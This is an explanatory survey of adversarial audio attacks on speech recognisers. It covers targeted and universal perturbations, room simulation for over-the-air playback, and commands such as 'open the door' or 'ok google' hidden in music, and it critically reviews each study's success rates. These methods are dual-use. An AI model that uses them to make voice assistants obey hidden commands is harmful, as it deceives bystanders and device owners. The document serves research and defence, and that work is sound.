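# Universal, synchronisation-free audio attacks on speech recognition, and the limits of playing them in real rooms

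## How speech recognisers work and what an attack on them needs

A speech recogniser turns speech into text or commands. Phone assistants, dictation programs, live captions and automatic meeting notes all use one, and nearly all recognisers now rely on neural networks. These networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are carefully computed sounds that an attacker adds to a recording. The added sound can make the recogniser output the wrong words, sometimes ones the attacker chose, while a person listening to the same recording still understands the original sentence.

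Early attacks mostly altered one recording at a time, and the attacker had that recording in advance. An attacker who wants to interfere with a live conversation doesn't have the speech in advance, so they need a sound that is universal (one fixed perturbation that works on many utterances the attacker has not heard) and synchronisation-free (effective without being aligned in time with the victim's speech). The sound must also still work after it has left a loudspeaker, crossed a room and entered a microphone. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which introduced the attack that most of this research builds on, listed both universal perturbations and playback over the air as open questions.

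### From sound wave to text

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and the device measures that voltage at regular intervals. Speech recognisers usually work with 16,000 of these measurements, called samples, per second, which is enough to represent frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. In the system that Carlini and Wagner attacked, each sample was a 16-bit whole number from −32,768 to 32,767. Five seconds of speech is a list of 80,000 numbers, and an attacker can change any of them.

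A single sample carries almost no information about words, so the recogniser cuts the list of samples into short overlapping pieces called frames. Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, uses 25-millisecond frames and starts a new one every 10 milliseconds (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). Each frame holds 400 samples and shares 240 of them with the next.

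A Fourier transform then converts each frame into a spectrum, the loudness at each frequency. Triangular filters add up the spectrum within each of a series of frequency bands (ÚFAL lecture slides, 2025). The bands follow the mel scale, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly like the resolution of human hearing. The original Whisper models keep the logarithm of 80 such bands, so one second of sound becomes 100 columns of 80 numbers. DeepSpeech, the older recogniser in Carlini and Wagner's experiments, takes 50 frames a second and compresses the spectrum further.

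A neural network turns these features into text. A programmer can write the whole chain, from raw samples to output probabilities, as a differentiable calculation. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network's weights and can use derivatives to work out how a tiny change to any one of the 80,000 samples would alter the output. In the black-box setting, the weights are hidden and the attacker has to do without those derivatives.

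### Three designs

The simplest design is the command classifier, which picks one label from a short fixed list. *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) introduced a collection of recorded single words for training such models to spot one of ten or fewer target words, with few false alarms from background noise or other speech. *AdvPulse* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2020) attacked a command classifier that takes one second of sound and returns a probability for each of ten words: "yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "on", "off", "stop" and "go". The most probable label was correct for 89.0% of undisturbed test recordings. The network computes features for each frame, then pools the features of all frames to make one decision. This helps an attacker because a burst of sound that covers only some of the frames still contributes to that decision.

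One method for open transcription, where the output may be any sequence of words, is connectionist temporal classification (CTC). A CTC recogniser gives each frame probabilities over the letters of the alphabet and a "blank" symbol. A fixed rule then turns the resulting row of symbols into text by merging repeated letters and then deleting the blanks. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the rule with the word "dinner". If the frames give d, i, i, n, blank, n, e, r, r, merging leaves d, i, n, blank, n, e, r, and deleting the blank gives "dinner". Without the blank, the two n's would also merge, giving "diner".

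Many rows of symbols, called alignments, collapse to the same text, so the probability of a text is a sum over all of them:

$$P(\text{text}\mid\text{sound})=\sum_{\text{alignments}}\ \prod_{\text{frames } i}P(\text{symbol}_i\mid\text{sound})$$

Suppose the letter "a" has probability 0.6 in one frame and 0.5 in the next, and the blank has the rest. The output "a" can arise as a–a (0.30), a–blank (0.30) or blank–a (0.20), so its probability is 0.80. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is small when the network gives the text a high probability and large when it gives it a low one. Engineers train the recogniser by lowering the loss for correct transcripts, and an attacker can lower it for a false one.

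A CTC recogniser predicts each frame's symbol from the audio, without using its predictions for other frames. It can therefore output letters from left to right while a person is still talking, but it learns little about which words are likely to follow which.

An encoder-decoder recogniser gives up some of that speed for context. Its encoder turns the whole stretch of sound into a series of vectors. Its decoder then produces the transcript one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and the probability of each token depends on the sound and on every token already produced:

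$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid\text{sound})=\prod_i P(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},\text{sound})$$

Whisper has this design. It processes audio in 30-second windows and outputs control tokens as well as words. These tokens mark the language, whether to transcribe or translate, the absence of speech, and the end of the transcript. They give an attacker targets that a CTC recogniser does not have. Changing an early token can also do more damage than in a CTC recogniser, because everything after it is conditioned on it. In a newer variant, the decoder is a large language model pretrained on large amounts of text, but it still produces its output one token at a time.

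### Counting errors, and the recognisers in use in 2026

Transcripts are usually scored by word error rate, which is the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions divided by the number of words in the correct text. If a person says "turn the heating off" and the recogniser outputs "turn eating of", it has made two substitutions and one deletion in four words, a rate of 75%. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a telephone call with six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion in a correct text of 13 words, a rate of 76.9%.

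The word error rate can exceed 100%, because insertions count as errors. If the person says "stop" and the output is "thank you very much", one substitution and three insertions make 400%. An empty transcript scores 100%, since every word is a deletion. So an attack that erases speech and one that invents it may have similar rates. The rate also doesn't reflect how much an error changes the meaning. Substituting "fifteen" for "fifty" counts the same as substituting "a" for "the", and Radford and colleagues found that removing formatting differences alone could cut the measured rate on some test sets by up to half. For targeted attacks, which aim for one particular output, researchers usually report a success rate instead, which is the share of attempts that gave the desired result by the study's own criterion.

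The largest public comparison of recognisers is the one that Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, maintain ("ASR" in the title stands for automatic speech recognition). On 27 March 2026 it covered 86 systems from 26 organisations. A selection, tested on short English recordings:

| Recogniser | How it produces text | Average word error rate | Seconds of sound processed per second |
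|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | encoder-decoder | 5.42% | 525 |
| Qwen3 ASR 1.7B (Alibaba) | language model as decoder | 5.76% | 148 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | transducer | 6.32% | 3,330 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | CTC | 7.40% | 2,730 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | encoder-decoder | 7.44% | 146 |

A transducer is a relative of CTC with a small extra network that keeps track of the output so far.

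There are few public figures on how widely each model is used, but download counts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, give a rough idea. Two users' lists from 2026 include these counts: BarzanAI's *ASR* gives 2.02 million for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, and tomdot-dev's *ASR* gives 1.05 million for Cohere's Transcribe. Whisper has slipped well down the accuracy ranking, but many other models still build on it. Srivastav and colleagues found that 32% of the open models have a Whisper-based encoder, whether they use it unchanged, retrain it or copy its structure. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) see this reliance on a few shared foundations as a security problem. The concern is reasonable, though a perturbation that works on one model does not necessarily work on all others with the same foundation. Commercial services such as ElevenLabs Scribe, AssemblyAI Universal and Google Chirp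 are black boxes by comparison, and the leaderboard gives no architecture for any of them.

### Decibels

Attack papers express the loudness of a perturbation in decibels. The difference in decibels between two sounds is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their powers, so every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. A 50 dB sound therefore has a tenth of the power of a 60 dB voice, and a 40 dB sound has a hundredth.

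The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is such a comparison, and its meaning depends on which two sounds it compares. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, divide the power of the original clip by the power of the perturbation, so a higher ratio means a quieter attack. In the example just given, this ratio is 10 dB. If an air conditioner in the same room hums at 40 dB, the ratio of perturbation to background noise is also 10 dB, but a higher value of that ratio means a louder attack.

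Average power can also mislead because it depends on the length of the averaging window. A half-second sound measures 13 dB quieter when averaged over a ten-second recording than when averaged over its own half second, even though it sounds the same to a listener.

### The basic attack, and what it achieved in 2018

Let *x* be the recording, δ the perturbation, *f* the recogniser and *t* the text the attacker wants. A targeted attack looks for the δ that minimises

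$$\ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big)+c\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the loss toward the target, such as the CTC loss. The second penalises the size of the perturbation, and the constant *c* sets the relative weight of the two. The attacker starts with an initial δ, runs *x* + δ through the recogniser and computes how the total would change with each sample of δ. The attacker then shifts every sample slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats the process from the new δ up to thousands of times. An untargeted attack, which only aims to cause errors, can instead raise the loss of the correct transcript.

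Carlini and Wagner applied this to Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a CTC recogniser, with full access to its weights. They took the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice, a public speech collection, and chose ten wrong phrases at random for each. Their program capped the perturbation's peak level, searched under that cap for a perturbation that produced the chosen phrase, then lowered the cap and resumed until the search failed. The attack produced an exact match for every pair of recording and phrase. On average, the perturbation's peak level was 31 dB below that of the speech, making its peak amplitude about one thirty-fifth as large. Generating one example took about an hour on a single graphics card, but batches of ten reduced this to a few minutes per example.

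Making DeepSpeech return an empty transcript for speech was easier than making it return a different sentence, and needed a perturbation below −45 dB. Making it transcribe classical music as a sentence was harder and took −20 dB on average. A perturbation at −18 dB could make it output 50 characters a second, one per frame, which is its maximum.

In all of these tests, the recogniser received the altered audio as a file. The examples stopped working when they were played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. In a simpler test, random noise too weak to disturb the recognition of ordinary speech had already been enough to destroy the false transcript. The attack depended on tens of thousands of small adjustments reaching the recogniser almost exactly as computed.

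### Prepared recordings and live speech

An attacker who brings a loudspeaker into the room faces one of two situations, which the literature has not always distinguished. In the simpler one, the attacker prepares all the audio in advance. They use a computer to add the perturbation sample by sample to a known carrier, such as a sentence or a song, then play the mixture through the loudspeaker. Nobody else needs to speak. The harm is that a device obeys or transcribes a phrase that bystanders did not notice.

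In the other situation, a person is speaking to the device and the attacker plays only the perturbation. Li and colleagues, who proposed a half-second sound for this purpose, point out that the attacker cannot know what the person will say or when. Either unknown defeats the basic attack. The objective above requires a particular recording *x*, which the attacker no longer has. It also assumes that δ and *x* start together. If the sound starts a tenth of a second late, every sample of δ arrives 1,600 samples later than the calculation assumed.

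The general remedy is to compute the perturbation against many recordings and many delays at once, in the hope that it will also work on new ones. How well it does depends on which recordings and delays the attacker sampled. A sound trained on one-second clips of ten command words may be universal over such clips but have no effect on free conversation, and a sound tested at delays within one second has no demonstrated effect outside that range. A prefix, a perturbation that comes before the speech and does not overlap it, makes the timing easier, but it still has to arrive before the words and in the same stretch of audio.

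Success with a prepared recording is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on live speech. An attacker who mixes the perturbation into the carrier in advance also controls the balance between them, which the loudspeaker preserves. When the perturbation is played while someone is talking, that balance changes whenever the person turns away from the microphone or raises their voice.

### What playback does to a sound

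Both situations share the room. A loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies more strongly than others, and so does a microphone. Between them the sound travels along a direct path and also by way of the walls, ceiling and furniture, so the microphone receives many delayed, weakened copies on top of one another. A room impulse response is a recording or simulation of this effect between one source position and one microphone position. It is what the microphone would pick up after a single very short click. With it one can predict the fate of any other sound:

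received sound = sound convolved with the room impulse response, plus noise

Convolution replaces each sample with a copy of the whole impulse response, scaled by that sample, and adds up the copies. If the room had only one echo, half as strong as the direct sound and arriving 10 milliseconds later after a detour of about 3.4 metres, each received sample would be the original sample plus half of the one from 160 samples earlier. A real room adds thousands of echoes, which carry over from one frame into the next. Ordinary speech remains recognisable, but a perturbation tuned to one exact waveform generally stops working.

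The speech and perturbation in a prepared mixture pass through the same impulse response because they play from the same loudspeaker. If the speech is live, there are two impulse responses, one from the person's mouth to the microphone and one from the attacker's loudspeaker to the microphone. Moving the person, the microphone or the loudspeaker changes at least one of them. The formula also covers only fixed, linear effects, so it leaves out others such as a small loudspeaker's distortion at high volume or a phone's noise suppression.

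The attacker cannot measure every room in advance but can prepare for a range of them. The standard method comes from work on images. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted altered pictures and objects that would fool an image classifier from many angles and in different light. Their method, expectation over transformation, optimises the perturbation for its average effect under many random distortions. In simplified form, the attacker minimises

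$$\mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\ell\big(f(T(x+\delta)),\,t\big)\Big]+c\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

where *T* is a distortion drawn at random and the symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over such draws. The program draws new distortions at each step, so a δ that depends on one particular distortion gains nothing lasting from it. For pictures, *T* might rotate, darken or blur. For sound it applies a randomly chosen room impulse response and adds noise, and for live speech it can also shift the perturbation in time.

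In simulation, 1,000 pictures made in this way received the attacker's label under 96.4% of random distortions on average. Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59. These are strong results for physical objects, but both are lower than the simulated average for flat pictures, and the gap between them shows that an average can hide large differences between objects. The researchers also point out that the simulated distortions only approximate real ones. For an audio attack, the corresponding approximation is the collection of impulse responses, and a sound that worked well with all of them may still fail in a room unlike any in the collection.

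Making a perturbation more robust also tends to make it louder. Athalye and colleagues report that withstanding a wider range of distortions generally requires a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner had to make theirs about 10 dB louder to withstand faint random noise alone, and a room distorts sound far more than that. Yakura and Sakuma were the first to include simulated rooms when calculating perturbations against DeepSpeech.

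## Yakura and Sakuma: making an adversarial sound survive a room

Yakura and Sakuma's 2018 attack, like Carlini and Wagner's, targets the speech recogniser DeepSpeech, needs full access to its weights, and hides a chosen phrase in an existing recording. Yakura and Sakuma use a piece of music. Their program filters the perturbation, adds it to the music, sends the mixture through a simulated room and adds noise. It then calculates the loss, which measures how far the recogniser's output is from the chosen phrase. The two attacks differ in how they process the audio before this calculation.

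### Filter, echoes and noise

The band-pass filter accounts for the limits of loudspeakers and microphones. It keeps only the part of the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz and leaves the music untouched. Without it, the program may put some of the perturbation at frequencies that a small loudspeaker barely reproduces, and the recogniser never receives that part. Yakura and Sakuma chose this band by experiment, after finding that it suffered less distortion. They justify the filter by noting that ordinary equipment is not made for sounds outside the range of human hearing, 20 to 20,000 Hz, but that can't be the whole reason, because DeepSpeech uses nothing above 8,000 Hz.

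For the echoes, Yakura and Sakuma gathered 615 impulse responses from five existing collections, built mainly for research on removing echo from recordings. The program estimates the average loss from a random sample of these responses. *AS2T* (2022), a paper on attacks against speaker recognition, points out that a recorded impulse response also contains the effect of the loudspeaker and microphone used to record it. The 615 responses therefore cover some of the equipment's distortion as well as the room's.

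White noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies, represents background sound and the faint hiss of the electronics. Real playback equipment also hisses before the sound enters the room, but Yakura and Sakuma added noise only after the simulated echoes because this made the optimisation easier and the results were robust enough.

With all three additions, the attacker minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{h,w}\Big[\ell\big(f(h*(x+B(\delta))+w),\,t\big)\Big]+c\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

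where *B* is the band-pass filter, *h* a randomly drawn impulse response, the asterisk stands for convolution, and *w* is the noise. The other symbols are those of the basic attack, with the music as *x*. The formula does not shift δ in time relative to *x*, because both leave the loudspeaker as one signal.

### Six sounds in a meeting room

Yakura and Sakuma used two four-second clips, one from Bach's first cello suite and one with singing, from "To The Sky" by Owl City. For each clip, they computed perturbations for three phrases: "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google". They played the results through a small loudspeaker in a meeting room, about 0.5 m from the microphone. In a second test, they broadcast the sounds by FM radio to a portable set in the same room and recorded its output. They played each sound ten times in each test and counted a success only when DeepSpeech transcribed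 it as exactly the chosen phrase.

For all six combinations of clip and phrase, they found a sound that succeeded every time in both tests. They also looked for quieter perturbations that succeeded at least half the time. The SNRs below compare the music with the perturbation.

| Music | Phrase | SNR at 100% success | SNR at 50% success or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | hello world | 9.3 dB | 11.9 dB |
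| Bach | open the door | 5.3 dB | 6.6 dB |
| Bach | ok google | 0.2 dB | 4.2 dB |
| Owl City | hello world | 11.8 dB | 12.2 dB |
| Owl City | open the door | 13.4 dB | 14.6 dB |
| Owl City | ok google | 2.6 dB | 8.7 dB |

At 13.4 dB, the perturbation has about 1/22 of the music's power. At 0.2 dB, it is almost as powerful as the music. The sung clip allowed a quieter perturbation for every phrase. Yakura and Sakuma suggest this is probably because singing already contains speech sounds that the perturbation can build on.

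To see which additions mattered, Yakura and Sakuma repeated the calculation for "hello world" with different combinations of the impulse responses, the filter and the noise. Each failed on its own, and the impulse responses also failed when paired with only the filter or only the noise. The filter and noise worked together without impulse responses, but the SNR fell to −4.2 dB for Bach and −3.8 dB for Owl City, meaning the perturbation had about two and a half times the power of the music. Adding the impulse responses to simulate echoes raised the SNRs to the 9.3 and 11.8 dB in the table, which reduced the perturbation's power by a factor of 22 for Bach and 36 for Owl City.

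Room simulation mattered less than one might expect. At half a metre, the attack worked without simulated echoes but not without the filter or the noise. Simulating them mainly affected how loud the perturbation had to be. However, the comparison covers only one phrase at one short distance.

### Picking the winners by playing them

Yakura and Sakuma's 100% success rate applies to six sounds that they selected for working every time. As the optimisation runs, the perturbation gets louder and the recogniser's output moves closer to the chosen phrase. For each combination of clip and phrase, they played about 500 intermediate versions ten times each, then reported the quietest one that never failed. Each combination took more than 18 hours in a quiet room, which is why they tried only three phrases.

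The impulse responses in the calculation came from other places, but Yakura and Sakuma used the same trials in the same room to pick the winners and to measure their success rates. They don't report retesting the winners. Selecting this way favours lucky versions as well as reliable ones. If the plays are independent, a version with a true success rate of 90% has a 12% chance of succeeding in all ten plays by loudspeaker and all ten by radio. Among 50 such versions, at least one will almost certainly succeed in all 20.

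An attacker would have to test the sound in the victim's room, or hope that a sound chosen elsewhere also works there. For *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, the researchers emailed the people who developed each attack. The survey lists Yakura and Sakuma's attack as untested in other acoustic environments and not expected to work in them.

Yakura and Sakuma also tested whether people would notice the attack by playing each of the six sounds to 25 online participants. Between 32% and 56% heard something abnormal, with comments such as "The music seemed a bit fuzzy". The participants were then told that the clip contained a voice and heard it again, but nobody could make out the phrase. After a third hearing, they were given eight phrases to choose from. At most two of the 25 picked the right one for any clip, and 64% to 76% said they were not sure. The SNR was a poor guide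 to what people noticed, since 48% heard something abnormal in the clip at 0.2 dB and 44% in the one at 13.4 dB.

### Whole sentences in simulated rooms

In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) attempted a harder task. They tried to make Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recogniser, transcribe one spoken sentence as another of about the same length, using a perturbation that listeners could not hear. To hide the perturbation they used masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter ones at nearby frequencies inaudible. Their program calculates how much added sound the speech can mask at each frequency and penalises only the part of the perturbation that exceeds this limit.

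In digital tests the method succeeded on all 1,000 recordings. Listeners reported background noise in 23% of the altered clips and 19% of the originals, a difference that was not statistically significant. But in simulated rooms, the same clips never produced the chosen sentence.

Qin and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 random rooms with a standard model of sound reflection. Their program first looks for a perturbation that works in one of these rooms. It then lets the perturbation grow somewhat louder and requires it to work in several randomly chosen rooms at once. They tested the result with 100 recordings in 100 new rooms generated the same way. Lingvo produced exactly the chosen sentence in 63% to 65% of attempts, but transcribed only 31% of undisturbed sentences without error in those rooms.

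The added robustness made the perturbation audible again. All listeners heard noise in the robust clips. Adding masking reduced that share to 83% but also cut the success rate to about 50%.

Qin and colleagues concede that their examples "do not play fully over-the-air". Part of the reason may be that their simulation includes echoes but no loudspeaker, microphone or background noise. Length may also matter, since a full sentence has more places for an error than "hello world". Their new test rooms came from the same generator as the training rooms, so the 63% to 65% result is weak evidence of how well that generator imitates a real room.

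### *Imperio*: random rooms, then real ones

In *Imperio*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) also computed their sounds in simulated rooms, then played them in real ones. They objected that Yakura and Sakuma's method needs access to the room, which is true of the selection by playback but not of the optimisation. They also discounted Szurley and Kolter's *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019), which combined generated impulse responses with a model of hearing. They said that this attack was tested only in an anechoic chamber, a room lined with material that absorbs reflections.

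Their own target was Kaldi, a hybrid recogniser, in which a neural network estimates which speech sound each frame contains and a separate search then finds the most likely sequence of words. The attack program simulates box-shaped rooms up to 15 m long and wide and up to 5 m high, with random positions for the loudspeaker and microphone. The reverberation time, the time a sound takes to fade by 60 dB, is also random, up to one second. The program switches to a new room after every ten steps of optimisation.

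For each setting, Schönherr and colleagues computed 20 altered recordings and played each five times, leaving out any that the added sound had pushed beyond the maximum level. The main tests were in a laboratory with adjustable reverberation, with the loudspeaker about 3 m from the microphone. At best, only 5 of the 20 recordings could produce the target text without error, using simulated impulse responses of 512 or 1,024 samples and a laboratory reverberation time of 0.42 seconds. When the reverberation time was 0.65 seconds, none of the recordings could produce the target text without error.

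Longer simulated responses of 8,192 samples produced 2 successes out of 20 at every reverberation time tested. They include later echoes, but they also made the perturbation louder. The SNR between the original audio and the perturbation, averaged over short segments, fell from 7.6 dB with 512 samples to 3.2 dB with 8,192.

With the longer responses, the attack also occasionally succeeded elsewhere, with 2 successes of 20 in a lecture room, 1 in a meeting room and 1 in an office. When the researchers put the loudspeaker under a table in the lecture room and the meeting room, the attack failed every time. One recording succeeded from outside the office, through an open door.

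Schönherr and colleagues also gave the attacker knowledge of the laboratory by simulating only rooms similar to it. To their surprise, this seemed to make the attack worse. For speech, the word error rate against the attacker's target was 42.2% with general rooms and 65.0% with these adapted ones, and a lower rate is better for the attacker. They conclude that an attacker is more likely to succeed without such knowledge. The counts of complete successes don't support that, because both types of room gave 6 out of 60. General rooms gave 5 successes with speech, 1 with music and none with birdsong, while adapted rooms gave 2 with each.

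Yakura and Sakuma argue that low success rates matter little, since an attacker can compute a batch of recordings and use the most robust one. A single success may be enough to do harm, but the attacker must first identify the most robust recording, and tests in another room can only give an indication of which one it is.

### *Metamorph*: from one metre to six

In *Metamorph*, Chen, Shangguan and colleagues (2020) first measured what goes wrong during playback. They played Carlini and Wagner's examples in an anechoic chamber, through a high-quality loudspeaker, to four phones half a metre away. Every transcript contained wrong characters, so the equipment alone defeated the attack. But the phones distorted the sound in similar ways, probably because manufacturers design their microphones for speech.

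Moving to an office made the results only slightly worse at 0.5 m, where the direct sound was much stronger than the reflections. At 8 m the reflections were closer in strength to the direct sound, the distortion varied more from place to place, and the attack never succeeded. These measurements help explain why Yakura and Sakuma did not need simulated echoes at 0.5 m.

The first version of Chen and colleagues' own attack on DeepSpeech optimises a perturbation for its average effect under 370 recorded impulse responses from four public collections, all of which Yakura and Sakuma had also used. The attack worked almost perfectly up to 1 m, about 60% of the time at 2 m, and not at all beyond that. Its success at short range seems to conflict with Yakura and Sakuma's finding that impulse responses alone were not enough. Chen and colleagues' better loudspeaker may explain the difference, but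 the experiments also differed in other ways.

They suspected that the perturbation was still too closely fitted to the 370 measurements. To counter this, they sorted the measurements into 21 groups by distance, room and equipment, and added a second neural network that tries to tell which group a received sound belongs to. If it can, the sound still carries traces of particular measurements. The program therefore adjusts the perturbation to produce the target phrase and mislead the second network at the same time. In simplified form, it minimises

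$$L_{\text{phrase}}+\gamma L_{\text{noise}}-\beta L_{\text{group}}$$

*L*<sub>phrase</sub> is the average CTC loss toward the target. *L*<sub>group</sub> is the second network's error, which has a minus sign because the attacker wants it to be large. *L*<sub>noise</sub> penalises perturbations whose effect changes when a little noise is added. The constants β and γ set the weights.

Chen and colleagues hid 20 phrases, such as "open the door" and "airplane mode on", in 9 music clips and 11 speech clips. They played each result 100 times at each of 29 locations in an office building. They had not used impulse responses from any of these locations. With a clear path to the microphone, the attack always succeeded at distances up to 5 m. It succeeded 90% of the time at 6 m and 50% at 8 m. With walls or partitions in the way, it succeeded more than 85% of the time at 11 of 20 locations. A version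 designed to sound better reached a 90% success rate only up to 3 m and fell to 5% at 8 m.

This is much stronger evidence than Yakura and Sakuma's, because the same sounds worked at many locations and over many more plays. Chen and colleagues were also less selective. They used trials at 3 m to set β and γ, but did not choose their sounds from hundreds of candidates. They list Yakura and Sakuma's success rate as 80%, not 100%, without giving a reason.

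The conditions still favoured the attacker. In the noise tests, the loudspeaker played at 75 dB, 40 dB above the background of a quiet room. Against that 35 dB background, success fell to about 90% with the loudspeaker at 55 dB and was low at 45 dB. On the cheapest of the four phones, the longer-range version succeeded only about 65% of the time.

The targets were also short for the length of the clips. Chen and colleagues found that packing more characters into a clip reduced the success rate, so they allowed at most one target character for every five frames. Yakura and Sakuma had used even fewer, about one for every 18 frames, since "hello world" has 11 characters and DeepSpeech divides four seconds of sound into 200 frames. The full sentences that Qin and colleagues tried to insert were a much harder test.

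The paper's listening study supports a weaker claim than the "Inaudible Commands" of its subtitle. As in Yakura and Sakuma's test, people missed the command but heard that something was wrong with the sound. Fifty volunteers compared the altered clips with the originals and judged only 2% to 12% to be the same. In at least 98% of the others, they noticed no change in the words, and they mostly blamed the noise on poor equipment.

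### The recipe in later work, and one recording at a time

Researchers still use random echoes and noise to prepare perturbations for playback. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) uses them to protect speakers' privacy, with Gaussian noise and 615 recorded impulse responses. Yakura and Sakuma also used 615, but from a partly different set of collections. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses random echoes and faint white noise to prepare music that causes errors in translation systems.

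Adversarial sounds are still difficult to make work in real rooms. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) used a similar method, which did substantially worse over the air than in simulation. A more recent attack, in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), did better. When recordings were played through a loudspeaker to smartphones, the word error rate was 78.23% for the altered ones and 7.45% for the unaltered ones. The test used a single indoor setting with a fixed volume, and the paper leaves other rooms, distances and noise levels to future work.

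Yakura and Sakuma, Qin and colleagues, Schönherr and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all assume that the attacker has the whole recording in advance. The calculation is also far too slow for live speech. *Imperio* needed about 80 minutes for ten seconds of audio with its shortest impulse responses, and *Metamorph* needed five to seven hours for six seconds. The attacker has to repeat it for each new recording. Chen and colleagues say their perturbation "only works for this audio I, not for other audio clips".

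## Neekhara and Abdoli: one perturbation for many recordings

Universal perturbations come from image recognition, where Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2017 that a single faint pattern could make a classifier mislabel most pictures. Two groups applied the idea to audio in 2019. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues attacked open transcription in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, and Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues attacked classifiers in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*. All the success rates they report come from digital tests.

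### The greedy method

Neekhara and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech, the CTC recogniser from Carlini and Wagner's experiments, with full access to its weights. Their method is greedy, meaning that it deals with one clip at a time and doesn't plan ahead. The perturbation δ starts as silence, and the program then works through the training clips:

1. Add δ to the next clip and transcribe the result. If the transcript is already wrong enough, move on to another clip.
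2. If not, find the smallest extra sound *r* that makes it wrong enough when added on top of δ.
3. Add *r* to δ.
4. Cut back every sample of the new δ that exceeds the allowed peak level.
5. After a full pass, measure the success rate on separate clips, and start another pass if it is too low.

"Wrong enough" is measured by the character error rate, which works like the word error rate but counts characters instead of words. Neekhara and colleagues compare DeepSpeech's transcripts of the same clip with and without the perturbation. They count a success only if the number of character edits between the two exceeds half the length of the original transcript.

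The number of wrong letters changes in jumps, which gives the program no slope to follow in step 2. It therefore minimises a smooth substitute:

$$c\,\lVert r\rVert^2-\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta+r),\,y_i\big)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the clip, *y<sub>i</sub>* its original transcript and ℓ the CTC loss. The minus sign means the program raises the loss of the original transcript. The program stops once the error rate passes 50%.

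These steps don't protect the clips that the program has already processed. A change that fools the 200th clip may undo the effect on the third, and step 4 discards part of each change. The method can work only if different clips share weaknesses, so that the changes reinforce one another. As evidence of this, Neekhara and colleagues found that random noise with the same peak level had a much lower success rate.

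Neekhara and colleagues trained on 5,000 clips from Common Voice and tested on its whole validation set. The perturbation was 150,000 samples long, about nine seconds. They cut off its end for shorter clips and added silence after it for longer ones.

| Allowed peak (in sample units) | Perturbation's peak relative to the speech | Success on DeepSpeech | Average character error rate | Success on WaveNet |
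|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −41.9 dB | 56.1% | 64% | not reported |
| 150 | −38.3 dB | 72.5% | 82% | 27.0% |
| 200 | −35.8 dB | 80.5% | 95% | 31.2% |
| 300 | −32.3 dB | 89.1% | 111% | 42.1% |
| 400 | −29.8 dB | 88.2% | 107% | 63.3% |

A peak of 300 is less than 1% of the available range and about 1/41 of the speech's peak. That makes the perturbation roughly as quiet as Carlini and Wagner's, each of which worked on one recording but made the recogniser output a chosen phrase.

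The last column shows how well the same perturbations worked on WaveNet, a recogniser with a different architecture that Neekhara and colleagues had not used to compute them. Many still worked, but they had to be louder. Neekhara and colleagues give no random-noise figures for WaveNet, so it is unclear how many of these errors random noise at the same level would have caused. It is also unclear how many training clips the method needs, because they credit the 80.5% result to 1,000 clips in one place and to 5,000 in another.

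### The penalty method

Abdoli and colleagues tested a version of the greedy method and proposed an alternative, which they call the penalty method. It lowers a single loss over a whole batch of clips. In simplified form, the attacker minimises

$$20\log_{10}\mathrm{RMS}(\delta)+\frac{c}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}G(x_i+\delta)$$

The first term is the perturbation's level in decibels, where RMS (root mean square) is a kind of average amplitude. *S* is the number of clips in the batch, and *G* is a penalty for clips that do not yet give the desired result. For a targeted attack,

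$$G=\max\Big(\max_{j\neq t}z_j-z_t,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

where *z<sub>j</sub>* is the classifier's score for label *j* and *t* is the target label. Suppose κ is 10, the value Abdoli and colleagues used for targeted attacks. If the target label trails its strongest rival by 3 points, *G* is 3. If it leads by 4, *G* is −4, and the program can still gain by increasing the lead. It stops gaining once the lead reaches 10. For an untargeted attack, *G* instead compares the correct label with the strongest wrong one.

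The greedy method skips a clip once the perturbation fools the model on it, however narrowly. The penalty method keeps adjusting the perturbation until it fools the model by a margin, which should help on new clips that differ a little from the training clips.

Abdoli and colleagues tried both methods on a speech command classifier that had won a public competition in 2017 and assigns one of 32 labels to each one-second clip. They computed the perturbations from 3,000 clips and tested them on 158,537 others. A targeted attack counted as successful if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label, and an untargeted attack if the label changed. The greedy method succeeded on 85.5% of test clips in targeted attacks and 83.4% in untargeted ones. The penalty method succeeded on 85.0% and 87.5%, respectively. The speech had 27 to 29 dB more power than the perturbation.

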